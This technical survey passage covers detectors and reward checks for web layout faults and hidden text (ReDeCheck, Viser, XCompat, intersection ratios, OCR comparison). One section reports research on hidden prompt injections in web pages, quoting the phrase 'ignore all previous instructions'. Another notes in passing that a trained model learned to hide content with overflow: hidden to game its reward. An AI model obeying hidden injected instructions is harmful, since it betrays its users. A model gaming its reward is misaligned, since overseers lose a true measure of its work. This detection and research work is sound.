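Of the 118 reports of collisions and protrusions, 83 (70%) described something that no user could see. The boxes did overlap or stick out, often by a lot, so the measurements were correct. The usual causes were invisible padding and containers with `overflow: hidden`.

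The 197 reports of visible faults came from only 33 distinct faults on 16 of the sites. One misaligned grid of icons produced 147 of the reports, because ReDeCheck reported many pairs of icons separately. A reward that subtracted points for each report would penalize a model 147 times for one mistake, so the reward should group related reports first.

Walsh and colleagues didn't measure how many faults ReDeCheck missed, but they found no further faults when they checked the same pages by hand at the widths suggested by five popular testing tools. Each tool's widths revealed 66 to 81% of the 33 faults, so a judge that renders a page at only a few widths will probably miss some.

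### Making elements transparent

Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2019), in *Automatic Visual Verification of Layout Failures in Responsively Designed Web Pages*, built Viser to sort the visible faults from the invisible ones. It takes a collision or protrusion from ReDeCheck, opens the page at a width where the fault occurs and finds the rectangle where the two boxes overlap. Then it takes three snapshots of that rectangle:

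1. N, with both elements transparent
2. B, with only the back element visible
3. F, with both elements visible

Viser hides an element by setting its opacity to zero, which keeps the element's place in the layout, because deleting it could move the rest of the page. For a collision, the published algorithm reports a visible fault if N differs from both B and F. For a protrusion, Viser also checks whether hiding the protruding element changes any pixels in the part outside the container.

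The boxes of the two 300 px cards in the earlier example overlap from x = 280 to 300. If each card has a transparent background and 20 px of padding around a coloured panel, the panels run from x = 20 to 280 and from x = 300 to 560. The overlap then contains only transparent padding, so a user sees it as a 20 px gap between the panels.

On a white page, all three snapshots of the strip are white, so Viser correctly classifies the collision as not visible. The table adds three variations, in which one or both panels extend into the strip.

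| What the strip contains | N | B | F | Viser's published rule | What a user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding of both cards | White | White | White | Not visible | A gap |
| Blue panel under transparent padding | White | Blue | Blue | Visible | Panels that touch |
| Blue panel under a grey panel | White | Blue | Grey | Visible | A covered panel |
| Text under a white panel | White | Text | White | Not visible | Text cut off |

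The rule is wrong in the second and fourth rows. In the second, the front card covers nothing, but B and F both differ from the empty page. In the fourth, the white panel hides the text but matches the page behind it, so F looks like N. Comparing B with F would correct both errors. A collision would then count as visible if the back element paints something in the strip (N ≠ B) and the front element changes it (B ≠ F). This follows from the published steps, but Althomali and colleagues don't report testing it.

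### Agreement with manual inspection

Viser classified 117 of the collisions and protrusions from the ReDeCheck study, on 20 pages. Althomali and colleagues left out one other report because they couldn't reconstruct its page. By default, Viser tests a fault at the narrowest width where it occurs. At that width, its results matched the earlier manual labels in 87.2% of cases, with 93.5% agreement for collisions and about 85% for both kinds of protrusion.

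Calling every report invisible would have agreed with the human labels 71% of the time, so the overall agreement needs some correction for chance. The published counts give a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. People had called 34 of the 117 reports visible, so without Viser 29% of the reports were worth acting on. Used as a filter, Viser would keep 36 reports, including 29 of those 34. Precision would rise from 29% to 81%, but five visible faults would be discarded.

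The seven extra reports that Viser kept weren't exactly mistakes, because pixels did change, but so slightly that people had ignored them. In two cases the change was only two pixels. A strict comparison of snapshots treats a two-pixel sliver the same as a covered price, so a reward would need a minimum size for changes or a penalty that grows with the changed area.

Viser missed five visible faults for different reasons. In two cases, ReDeCheck had reported the wrong elements. In another, a container with `overflow: hidden` had cut the content off, so making the content transparent changed nothing. Viser also couldn't bring one off-screen element into view for a snapshot. In the last case, text had run off the side of the page onto a blank area. It covered nothing, but a reader had to scroll sideways to reach it.

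Agreement fell to 82.9% in the middle of the range of widths and 77.8% at the widest point. Much of this decline is correct behaviour, because people had labelled the range as a whole and some faults are visible only in the narrower windows. On one site, the boxes of two elements overlapped invisibly in a window 934 px wide. At 933 px, one of the elements dropped onto a new line and partly covered the content above. An invisible overlap can therefore be a sign of a visible fault at a slightly different width, although a judge can check for that directly by rendering the page at more widths.

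Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2021) tested Verve, the successor to Viser, on the old pages and 20 new ones (*Automated visual classification of DOM-based presentation failure reports for responsive web pages*). On the new pages, 63 of the 73 reported collisions and protrusions (86%) were invisible, an even higher share than on the old pages. Verve's classifications matched the manual labels for 91.8% of these 73 reports. Most of the new pages were templates based on one design framework, so they may be padded in similar ways.

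Verve also handles wrapping and small-range faults, but less consistently. Its agreement with people fell from 78.6% on the old pages to 64.7% on the new ones for wrapping faults, and from 98.5% to 73.6% for small-range faults. Verve detects small-range faults by comparing the colours of page regions at neighbouring widths, using thresholds the researchers had set on the old pages. The 147 reports from the single grid of icons make up three quarters of the old small-range cases. The new pages had no real small-range faults, so the researchers inserted some.

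### Pages written by models

ReDeCheck and Viser date from before models wrote many web pages. In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied model-written pages and built a detector, XCompat, for them. They had eight tools copy 60 existing pages from screenshots, and filtering left 254 usable copies. They rendered each copy in nine combinations of browser and device, three of them on phones, then paired the Chrome on Windows version with each of the other eight, giving 2,032 pairs. Two annotators marked a pair as incompatible if the second version had a fault that a user would notice and that wasn't a sensible adaptation to a smaller screen. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95).

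Of the 203 pages used for the main analysis, 68% had at least one such fault. The rate ranged from 26% for the commercial tool v0 to 100% for GPT-5.1 without a special tool. Among 60 pages written by people, it was 40%. The models' higher rate may be partly because the prompts didn't require pages to work on phones. Copying a page accurately didn't guarantee robustness, since the pages from one system had the highest scores for text and position but an incompatibility rate of 84%.

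Almost all of these faults appeared on phones rather than in a different desktop browser, and 88% of the incompatible pairs had a fault that affected the whole page. The most common cause, found in 46% of the faulty pages, was a missing or misused viewport tag, the line of HTML that sets the page's layout width on a phone. Without it, a phone lays the page out at desktop width and then shrinks it. On a phone 390 px wide, a page laid out at 980 px shrinks to about 40% of its size, so 16 px text appears about 6 px high. The computed font size is still 16 px and no boxes overlap, so checks of font size and overlap would find nothing wrong.

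XCompat has two modules. The page-level module uses the DOM and the browser's viewport data to check the layout width, how much of the width the content fills, and whether anything overflows sideways. It also checks the screenshot for large blank areas that are absent from the desktop version, and the DOM for a large change in the number of overlaps. The element-level module matches elements between the two versions and checks for missing elements and changed proportions, such as a stretched photograph. If either module finds a fault, XCompat marks the pair as incompatible.

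Guo and colleagues set three main thresholds by hand: 800 px for the layout width, 0.75 for the share of the width that content fills, and 2.0 for content that is too wide for a phone. Moving each one by 5 to 10% changed no verdicts on the test set. They tested XCompat, ReDeCheck and two language models on 408 pairs from pages they hadn't used to design XCompat. The language models received either DOM data alone or DOM data with both screenshots.

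| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeCheck | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5, DOM data | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5, DOM data and screenshots | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, DOM data | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, DOM data and screenshots | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| XCompat | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

These figures imply that ReDeCheck flagged about 125 of the 309 sound pairs and XCompat flagged eight. The comparison puts ReDeCheck at a disadvantage because it has no rule for a page that simply shrinks. It also provides little evidence about confirming faults in pixels, because XCompat doesn't do that for individual elements. XCompat's advantage probably comes mostly from checking for the faults that these pages have. Without the page-level module, its recall falls to 0.19.

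Adding screenshots made both language models worse. With them, GPT-5.5 found about eight more faults but raised about 30 more false alarms. Guo and colleagues suggest that full-page screenshots contain many harmless differences that distract the model. This is plausible, and DOM data such as the layout width already reveals the most common faults almost directly. The result might differ for overlaps, which occurred in only 5.5% of the incompatible pairs, or with cropped screenshots instead of full-page ones.

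XCompat made 19 errors on the test set. It missed 11 faults, including five where content ran off the screen by too little to reach its thresholds. The other eight errors were false alarms, caused by small shifts in coordinates that the annotators considered negligible. Viser's exact comparison might not rule these out, because a shift of a few pixels changes the image. Ruling them out requires a tolerance for small differences.

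### Which findings to confirm

Suppose a reward starts at 1 and loses 0.1 for every overlap the browser reports. In one rollout, a button covers part of a price, so the page scores 0.9. Another page has three overlaps in transparent padding and scores 0.7, although a user would see nothing wrong. GRPO would push the model towards the page with the covered price. If the reward counts only overlaps that change a painted pixel, the scores become 0.9 and 1.0, so the page with no visible fault scores higher.

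These false alarms are consistent, so a model trained on them would learn to avoid padding and negative margins even where they are harmless. Checking the pixels to confirm a fault therefore makes most sense for collisions and protrusions, where the harm depends on what the boxes contain. AeSlides' collision metric uses a list of exemptions instead.

Other findings don't need this pixel check, and it could dismiss real faults. A page that scrolls sideways on a phone is a problem for the user even if the overflowing content covers nothing, and so is a desktop layout shrunk to fit a phone. The check also can't rule out a fault when a container has cut off an element's content, since the hidden content looks the same whether it is transparent or not.

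Some false alarms pass a pixel check because the overlap is visible and intended. *WebOverlay* (2026), a study of detecting pop-ups and banners on web pages, found that harmless chat bubbles set off HTML-based rules and also misled vision models. A chat bubble covers part of the page, so a pixel check would confirm the overlap.

### The cost in rendering time

Viser took a median of 0.8 seconds per report, not counting the time to load the page and resize the window. Verve took about 4 seconds, partly because it pauses for 200 milliseconds after every resize, scroll or opacity change to let the page settle. Viser did not pause, and in one case it took a snapshot while an element was still partly transparent.

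Confirming two findings per page at Viser's speed would add 1.6 seconds to each page. For a training run of 50,000 pages, roughly the size of the one in AeSlides, that is 22 hours of machine time, or a little over an hour on each of the 20 machines that AeSlides used. At Verve's speed, each machine would need about five and a half hours. The AeSlides checks take about 4 seconds per page, so confirmation would increase the measuring time by 40% at Viser's speed and triple it at Verve's.

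Rendering every page at many widths would take far longer. ReDeCheck took up to a minute on 15 of its 26 pages and longer on the others. At one minute per page, 50,000 pages would keep 20 machines busy for about 42 hours. A reward function could instead render each page at two or three widths and confirm only the collisions and protrusions found there. XCompat's analysis takes 0.13 seconds per pair, excluding rendering.

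Confirmation can also be faster than in Viser. The judge already has a screenshot with both elements visible, so it can hide the front element, take one new snapshot of the shared strip and compare the two. If nothing changes, the front element paints nothing there, and the judge can drop the finding. The two padded cards would need only this one extra snapshot. If the strip changes, the judge needs another snapshot with both elements hidden.

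Turning off animations in advance would make the pauses largely unnecessary. A rule from *DiffSpot* (2026), a benchmark of small visual differences between web pages, could catch any remaining movement. *DiffSpot* checks that a CSS edit has changed only the intended element by requiring some pixels to change inside the element's bounding box and none outside it. If the judge hides a card and pixels change outside its box, something else on the page has probably moved between the snapshots, and the judge should repeat the test. The rule would need to allow for shadows, which extend beyond an element's box.

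## Content that is in the page but not in view, and the reverse

While invisible overlaps can make a page score too low, invisible text can make it score too high, because a program that searches the DOM counts the text as present. AesCode's text check, for example, gives full credit to a heading behind an opaque panel. A judge can avoid this by testing whether each piece of text is in view, but no single browser function detects every way of hiding text.

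### Which measurements reveal hidden text

Four browser measurements help detect hidden text. The bounding box gives an element's position and size, and checkVisibility returns true or false for an element. A hit test, which scripts run with elementFromPoint, returns the topmost element that would receive a click at a given point. The intersection ratio, defined in W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023), is the share of an element's bounding box that remains after clipping. The table shows which ways of hiding text each measurement detects.

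| How the page hides the text | Bounding box | checkVisibility, all options on | Hit test | Intersection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `display: none` | Yes | Yes | No box to test | Yes |
| `visibility: hidden` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero opacity | No | Yes | No | No |
| Same colour as the background | No | No | No | No |
| Position off the canvas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping by a container | No | No | Yes | Yes |
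| Another element on top | No | No | Usually | No |

An element with `display: none` has no box, so `getBoundingClientRect()` returns zeros. An element with `display: contents` has no box either, but its text appears as usual. According to pub.dev's *checkVisibility method*, the function returns false in both cases, so a judge that relied on it would report some visible text as hidden. Measuring the lines of text with `Range.getClientRects()` instead avoids this mistake.

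Text hidden with `visibility: hidden` or zero opacity still takes up space in the layout, so its bounding box is normal. In W3C's specification, `checkVisibility` tests for these two only if the script turns on the matching options. The opacity test checks whether the element or any ancestor has an opacity of exactly 0. The ancestors matter because a paragraph inside a fully transparent card still has a computed opacity of 1. Text with an opacity of 0.01 passes the test, although nobody could read it. A judge can catch such text by multiplying the opacities of the element and all its ancestors.

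These gaps matter less if a judge uses checkVisibility only as a first filter. One participant in W3C TAG's *Element.checkVisibility review* describes this as the intended use, with scripts calling the function to decide whether to measure an element.

None of the four measurements detects white text on a white page, but a program can find it by comparing the computed colours of the text and its background. The usual measure is the contrast ratio from web accessibility guidelines, which runs from 1 for identical colours to 21 for black on white. If the text's own element has a transparent background, the program has to use the background colour of the nearest ancestor that has one. That colour will be wrong if a photograph or another element lies between the text and that ancestor.

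Text at `left: -9999px` has a box of normal size, but users can't scroll to it, because an ordinary page doesn't scroll to the left of its starting point. A paragraph 2,000 px down the page is also outside the window at first, but users can scroll to it. So the judge should test an element's position on the page, not just in the window.

### The clipped card

Suppose a card is 120 px high, with `overflow: hidden` and no padding. It contains a paragraph with nine lines of 20 px each, so the paragraph is 180 px high. A user sees the first six lines, and the card cuts off the last three, which might include the price. But the paragraph's bounding box is still 180 px high, `checkVisibility()` returns true, and a search of the HTML finds every word.

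To detect the loss, a program can intersect the paragraph's box with the area inside the card's borders:

visible share = (300 × 120) / (300 × 180) = 0.67

The intersection ratio is calculated the same way, but includes the clip area of every ancestor and then the window, because any ancestor can cut off more text. If the card were in a row that was 100 px high and also hid its overflow, only 100 of the 180 px would show, and the ratio would be 0.56. Comparing scrollHeight with clientHeight would also reveal both cuts, but each container would need its own comparison.

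A DOM ancestor that hides overflow doesn't always clip the elements inside it. For example, a header that hides overflow may contain an absolutely positioned menu. If the browser positions the menu relative to something outside the header, the menu can extend below the header and remain visible. A program that checked each DOM parent in turn would wrongly report the menu as cut off. IntersectionObserver, the browser function that supplies the ratio, avoids this error because it follows the chain of containing blocks, the boxes that the browser uses to position each element.

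By default, everything below the first screen has a ratio of 0. Making the window as tall as the page would fix this but could change the layout, because some sections take their height from the window. It is safer to use the rootMargin option with a bottom margin of 10,000 px, which lets the judge measure text far down the page. W3C specifies that the option doesn't affect clipping by other ancestors, so the card's ratio is still 0.67.

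A single ratio also doesn't show which words are missing. The program can find them by intersecting the clip area with each line's rectangle. In the example, lines 7 to 9 have no visible area. If the card were 110 px high, line 6 would be half visible, with its letters cut through the middle.

### Covered text

The ratio doesn't account for occlusion, so text behind an opaque panel can have a ratio of 1. A hit test is a better way to find such text. The program picks a point on the text and looks up the topmost element there. If that is the text's own element or a descendant of it, the text counts as uncovered at that point.

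Testing one point isn't enough to show whether an element is partly covered. If a badge covers the last 50 px of a price 200 px wide, a test at the centre misses the overlap. Tests at 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 px find one covered point in five, which is close to the true share of 25%.

Hit testing is meant for clicks, so it skips elements that ignore pointer events. Designers often give decorative layers `pointer-events: none` so that users can click on whatever lies underneath. If such a layer is opaque and covers a heading, the hit test still returns the heading. The judge can avoid this error by setting `pointer-events: auto` on every element before the test, which doesn't change how the page looks.

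False alarms are also common. Designers may lay a transparent link over a card to make the whole card clickable. The hit test then returns the link at every point, so all of the card's text seems to be covered. An element with zero opacity has the same effect. W3C leaves the details of hit testing out of its specification, so results may differ between browsers.

The second version of IntersectionObserver tracks occlusion directly and adds a value called isVisible. The first detects only clipping, according to the slides *IntersectionObserver V2*. According to web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best*, isVisible can be false for an element that is fully visible, but it must never be true for one that is covered or altered. It should therefore be false for text under a layer that ignores pointer events.

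The false results occur because the browser saves time by calculating with rectangles instead of checking every pixel. If the empty corner of a round button's box lies over a word, isVisible may be false although the button doesn't touch the word. An overlying element with zero opacity shouldn't cause this problem, since a browser test on Searchfox requires the browser to ignore such elements, but a transparent link with normal opacity still might.

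A judge could therefore accept a true value as evidence that nothing covers the text, and confirm a false one by comparing pixels, as Viser does for overlaps. It would still need the intersection ratio to detect clipping and a contrast check to detect white text on white. Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not Firefox or Safari, which isn't a serious obstacle because a judge can choose its browser. The value would be useful because VLMs did no better than chance at telling visible elements from partly covered ones in Jahin and Parvez's test.

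### Content that is hidden on purpose

Many pages hide content by design. A carousel shows one slide at a time, a closed menu hides its links, and a tab panel stays out of view until a user chooses its tab. Designers also move labels for screen readers off screen or shrink them to 1 px. A reward that penalized all hidden content would train a model to avoid useful components and write less accessible pages.

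Scrollable boxes are the easiest exception. If a container's computed overflow is auto or scroll, a user can normally reach the rest of its content. For menus, tabs and carousels, the judge can operate the control and measure again.

A web test in Alibaba's *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a system in which AI agents rebuild existing applications, checks whether clicking a tab reveals its panel. The test finds the tab by its role and name, then uses the tab's aria-controls attribute to find the panel. The panel's aria-hidden attribute must be true before the click and false afterwards, and the panel must then contain the expected sentence. These attributes are meant for screen readers and may not match what is on the screen, so a judge should also repeat its visibility tests after the click.

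The penalty could then depend on text that never comes into view:

lost share = text out of view in every tested state / all text

A carousel with four equally long slides hides 75% of its text in the first screenshot. If three clicks on the "next" button bring up the other slides, none of the text is lost, but if the button doesn't work, that 75% stays hidden.

Deliberate truncation is harder to recognise. A news card can reasonably end in an ellipsis if it links to the full article, but an order total of "$1,2…" is useless. Both may have the same computed `text-overflow` value, so the judge has to consider what the text is for, and a VLM can probably do that better than a fixed rule. A rule that exempts every ellipsis would also be easy to exploit. The AeSlides model learned to cut off content with `overflow: hidden`, and it could have learned to add an ellipsis just as easily.

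### Hidden text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applied many of these tests to real pages to find instructions addressed to AI systems, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Site owners usually want to hide such instructions from human visitors, so the instructions provide many examples of hidden text.

The researchers found 4,608 of these texts in ordinary HTML elements. They opened the pages in headless Chrome, waited 30 seconds, looked for each text in the DOM and tested the element containing it. By then, 1,583 texts had disappeared, and another 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. The tests classified 2,703 (92%) of the remaining 2,939 as hidden and 236 as visible.

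| Criterion for hidden text | Texts |
|---|---|
| Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 |
| Another element on top in a hit test | 1,860 |
| Position outside the visible window | 1,802 |
| Font size of 1 px or less | 1,358 |
| Width or height of 1 px or less | 851 |
| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | 281 |
| Clipping with clip or clip-path | 108 |
| Negative z-index, behind other layers | 29 |
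| Zero opacity | 20 |
| Large negative offset or indent | 20 |

The counts add up to 8,726, so each hidden text met more than three criteria on average. The most common combination was tiny type, low contrast and another element covering the text. A judge that checked only display, visibility and opacity would have missed most of these texts.

However, the criteria are too broad for judging layouts. Medium grey text (#808080) on white has a contrast ratio of 3.9, so it would count as hidden although most people can read it. The position test compares the element with the visible window, so if it runs before any scrolling, it will also count ordinary text below the first screen as hidden. Some of the 2,703 texts may therefore be readable, but at least the 1,358 with a font size of 1 px or less are not.

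The tests could also miss the clipped card, because they check for the properties clip and clip-path, while the card uses overflow. A hit test at the centre of the paragraph, 90 px down, would show it as uncovered, because the card cuts the text off only at 120 px.

### Comparing the page's text with what OCR reads

A program can compare the text in the document with the text in the rendered image instead of testing for each way of hiding text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) does this for web pages and PDFs, again to find hidden instructions to AI systems. It first checks whether each block of text resembles such an instruction. If so, it crops the rendered page to the block's bounding box, runs OCR on the crop and lists the words that are in the document but not in the OCR output.

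Comparing the DOM text with OCR output can reveal hidden text that all the browser measurements miss. Murray made a font in which every character is blank. Words set in this font are in the DOM, and their computed colour, bounding boxes and hit tests are normal, but OCR finds nothing. OCR could also read text that people can't see, such as near-white text (#fefefe) on a white background, which has a contrast ratio of 1.01, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

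PhantomLint detected the hidden text in all 26 purpose-made test documents, 10 of them web pages. It also detected at least part of the hidden text in all 113 real documents that contained any, 24 of them web pages. It raised no false alarms on six documents with visible instructions. Among 3,257 papers from a machine learning conference, it wrongly flagged three, a false-alarm rate of 0.092%. OCR had misread non-English letters in two of them and very small type in the third.

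A layout judge would probably raise more false alarms. The conference papers were all PDFs, and the program used OCR only on passages that resembled instructions to an AI, whereas a layout judge would have to read every block. If OCR had an independent 1% chance of misreading each block, 63% of sound pages with 100 blocks would have at least one false alarm. Flagging a block only when OCR misses a larger share of its words, such as a fifth, would remove most of these false alarms and still catch the clipped card, which loses a third.

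The comparison can also miss hidden words, because it counts a word as visible if OCR finds it anywhere in the cropped image. The clipped paragraph's box extends 60 px below the card. If another card starts there and contains the words "per month", the comparison will count the same words in the hidden part of the paragraph as visible.

PhantomLint is also slow. It took an average of 44 seconds for each of the real documents on a laptop, about 11 times as long as the AeSlides checks take per slide. A reward could use OCR only for required text, or only where the faster tests give conflicting results.

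### Visible content that the DOM describes poorly

The DOM can also lack information about things that a user sees clearly, such as the contents of a chart drawn on an HTML canvas. The canvas is a single element with one bounding box, and the bars, lines and labels inside it are only pixels. A collision check can't detect two overlapping labels because they have no boxes to compare. AesCode can check chart data because it requires a library whose data it can read, but the right data can still be drawn illegibly.

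*RECREATIONWORLD* tests such content with both a program and a VLM. In a test of a graphing calculator for Android, the program enters x² and checks that a graph has appeared and that no numeric result has. A VLM then checks the screenshot for a U-shaped parabola. The program's check would also pass if the graph were a straight line.

For images, the DOM provides a box, a file address and often a text description. If the file fails to load, the image's natural width is 0, which a program can detect. But it can't tell from these data that the picture shows the wrong product, or that cropping has cut off a person's head. Words inside the picture are also missing from the DOM text.

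Pseudo-elements are decorations that CSS adds before or after an element's content, such as a "Sale" badge. A script can read their computed styles, but they aren't DOM elements, so getBoundingClientRect can't measure them and a list of element boxes leaves them out. A hit test on the badge returns the element the badge belongs to, so if a price's badge covers the digits, the test returns the price and misses the overlap.

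The browser also usually draws an empty rectangle when no available font has a character, even though the DOM contains the correct one. With some icon fonts, a failed download turns a shopping cart icon into the words "shopping_cart", while the computed font family still lists the missing font. A user would notice either fault immediately, and a VLM has a reasonable chance of detecting it too.

### Two recreations of one app

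Two results in *RECREATIONWORLD* (September 2026) show how far program checks and visual checks can diverge. Two models rebuilt ConnectYou, an Android app with a messages screen. The program checks read Android's description of the interface, which plays a similar role to the DOM, and a VLM judged screenshots against written statements about the original app.

| Model | Receives screenshots | Visual score |
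|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Yes | 61.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | No | 45.2 |

The two versions had almost the same programmatic scores, 41.9 and 40.7. Both had the messages screen and its warning text, but GLM-5.3's version lacked the warning symbol and a large illustration, and its spacing was different. GLM-5.3 had worked only from text descriptions of the interface it was supposed to copy.

The researchers present the pair as a diagnostic example, not a controlled ablation. The models differ in much more than access to images, so the visual gap can't be attributed to image access alone. The sample is also small. The visual scores are consistent with 19 and 14 passes out of 31 tests. The VLM judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, comes from the same family as the higher-scoring model, although specific statements about a missing symbol leave little room for favouritism.

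The gap of about 15 points on ConnectYou is also unusually large. Across all 250 tasks on five platforms, Qwen3.8-Max scored 35.5 on the program checks and 34.1 on the visual ones, while GLM-5.3 scored 26.3 and 22.5. GLM-5.3 therefore lost only 2.4 points more than Qwen3.8-Max between the two kinds of check. Averages over many apps can hide large disagreements about a single screen, which matters because a reward has to score single screens.

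In an example of the opposite disagreement, Qwen3.8-Max's version of a battery app, also on Android, passed every visual test but scored only 55.1 on the program checks. Its screens matched the written statements, but much of the tested behaviour was wrong.
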